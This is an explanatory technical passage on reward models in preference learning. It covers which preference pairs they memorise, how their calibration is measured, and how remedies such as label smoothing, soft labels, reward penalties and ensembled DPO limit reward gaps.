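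### What real reward models memorise

OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model overfitted after a single pass over shuffled pairs, and at larger scale a second pass can make performance collapse.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which pairs cause this. They trained 25 reward models, each on a different subset of the data, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability the 20 models give its label minus the average probability the other 5 give it. They used Llama-3.2-1B and two datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs).

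The models were deliberately trained for three passes, although results on validation data were best after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass because the models had already trained on the same pairs.

The models mostly memorised pairs that should have been easy. When users had scored the chosen response far above the rejected one, models trained on the pair were very confident in its label, but models that had not seen it did hardly better on it than on pairs with closer scores. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of capacity, because an ideal reward model would recognise easy cases by general rules and memorise only difficult ones.

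The PRISM training loss included the difference in user scores, which may have caused part of this effect, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no direct access to such scores. Another possible cause is the distance between representations, since responses that people score very differently probably also differ more as texts, which leads to larger updates. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this explanation.

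The reward models also learned facts about how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 language models. The reward models learned to prefer the style of some of these, so they had to memorise the cases in which a usually favoured model lost. In Community Alignment, the preferences of users with at most secondary education were harder to predict when the reward models had not been trained on them. The main difference between these users and the others was that they had joined in a later recruitment wave.

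On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. They memorised exceptions, such as pairs where users preferred a short answer or a refusal.

These are statistical associations, and the scores are noisy because each pair has only five held-out models. A partial replication with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. For all the models, training updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the full network, which usually reduces memorisation.

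### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. Among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response should win 80% of the time. An overfitted model can be accurate and still badly calibrated, because its reward gaps are too large.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group pairs by predicted probability, find the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. If a model predicts 95% for 100 pairs and gets 75 of them right, that group is off by 20 percentage points. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pair in both orders, because a dataset that always lists the chosen response first would otherwise contain only one outcome. In its comparison of methods for estimating a reward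 model's uncertainty, the model's size and starting point mattered most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. They converted the four rewards into probabilities using the Bradley-Terry model's extension to several options. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in maths a small error can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well.

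The benchmark treats one answer as correct, so this test can't show whether a reward model reflects disagreement among people. A model with very large reward gaps assigns a probability near 1 to each of its choices, so its calibration error is close to its error rate. This explains part of the link between calibration and accuracy.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses a more direct test, comparing a reward model's predictions for pairs on which labellers agree with its predictions for pairs on which they disagree. Training on one combined label per pair makes this test harder to pass. The majority label is the same whether three of four labellers prefer A or all four do, so the model's target is an infinite gap in both cases.

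### What each remedy fits

The common remedies all keep gaps finite, but they lead to different preference probabilities. The table shows the final gap between A and B, followed in brackets by the predicted probability that A wins, for free rewards and η = 0.1. The true win rate is 73.1%.

| Remedy | One label, "A over B" | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite (100%) | 1.00 (73.1%) |
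| Stopping after 14 steps | 1.04 (73.9%) | 0.47 (61.7%) |
| Label smoothing of 10% | 2.20 (90%) | 0.78 (68.5%) |
| Soft label of 73.1% | 1.00 (73.1%) | 1.00 (73.1%) |
| Penalty of 0.05 × gap² | 1.63 (83.7%) | 0.68 (66.3%) |

The result of early stopping depends on the step size, how often each pair appears, and how far apart the two representations are, so it doesn't fit any fixed distribution. Stopping after fourteen steps happens to give nearly the right gap here, 1.04, but it would give the same gap if A and B were equally good.

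Label smoothing of 10% treats each label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong. The loss for a single label is then lowest at a predicted probability of 90%, so the gap stops growing at log 9, or about 2.2. In general, the model fits 0.1 + 0.8 × the recorded win rate, which pulls every probability towards 50% however many labels there are. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability, but the gap can still grow without limit.

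Soft labels replace the recorded winner with a probability, and the model fits that probability. A developer could use 0.999 for a pair whose answer is certain and 0.5 for a tie, which correspond to reward gaps of 6.9 and 0. These probabilities are hard to estimate from a few human labels. If three people label each pair and A's true win rate is 73.1%, all three agree in 41% of cases, so the average label is still 0 or 1. Probabilities from an AI judge avoid this, but the reward model then learns any calibration errors the judge makes.

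A penalty on the size of the rewards allows larger gaps where there is more evidence. Its effect disappears with unlimited data if the developer weakens the penalty as the dataset grows. Iterative data smoothing amounts to this remedy in the simple case above.

Not every penalty limits the gaps. *RewardUQ* penalises the squared sum of the chosen and rejected rewards, which is zero for rewards of 100 and −100, even though the gap is 200. This penalty pushes the pair's average reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine, towards zero. *RewardUQ* also penalises the distance of the parameters from their starting values, which does restrain the gaps.

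*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several language models on separate parts of the preference data, leaving each model's loss unchanged, and combines them with a worst-case rule that favours responses on which the models agree. A single wrong label such as "C over A" affects only one model, so the others can keep C from winning. For free scores, the method's guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of one good language model, while guarantees for DPO require coverage of every language model that training could produce.
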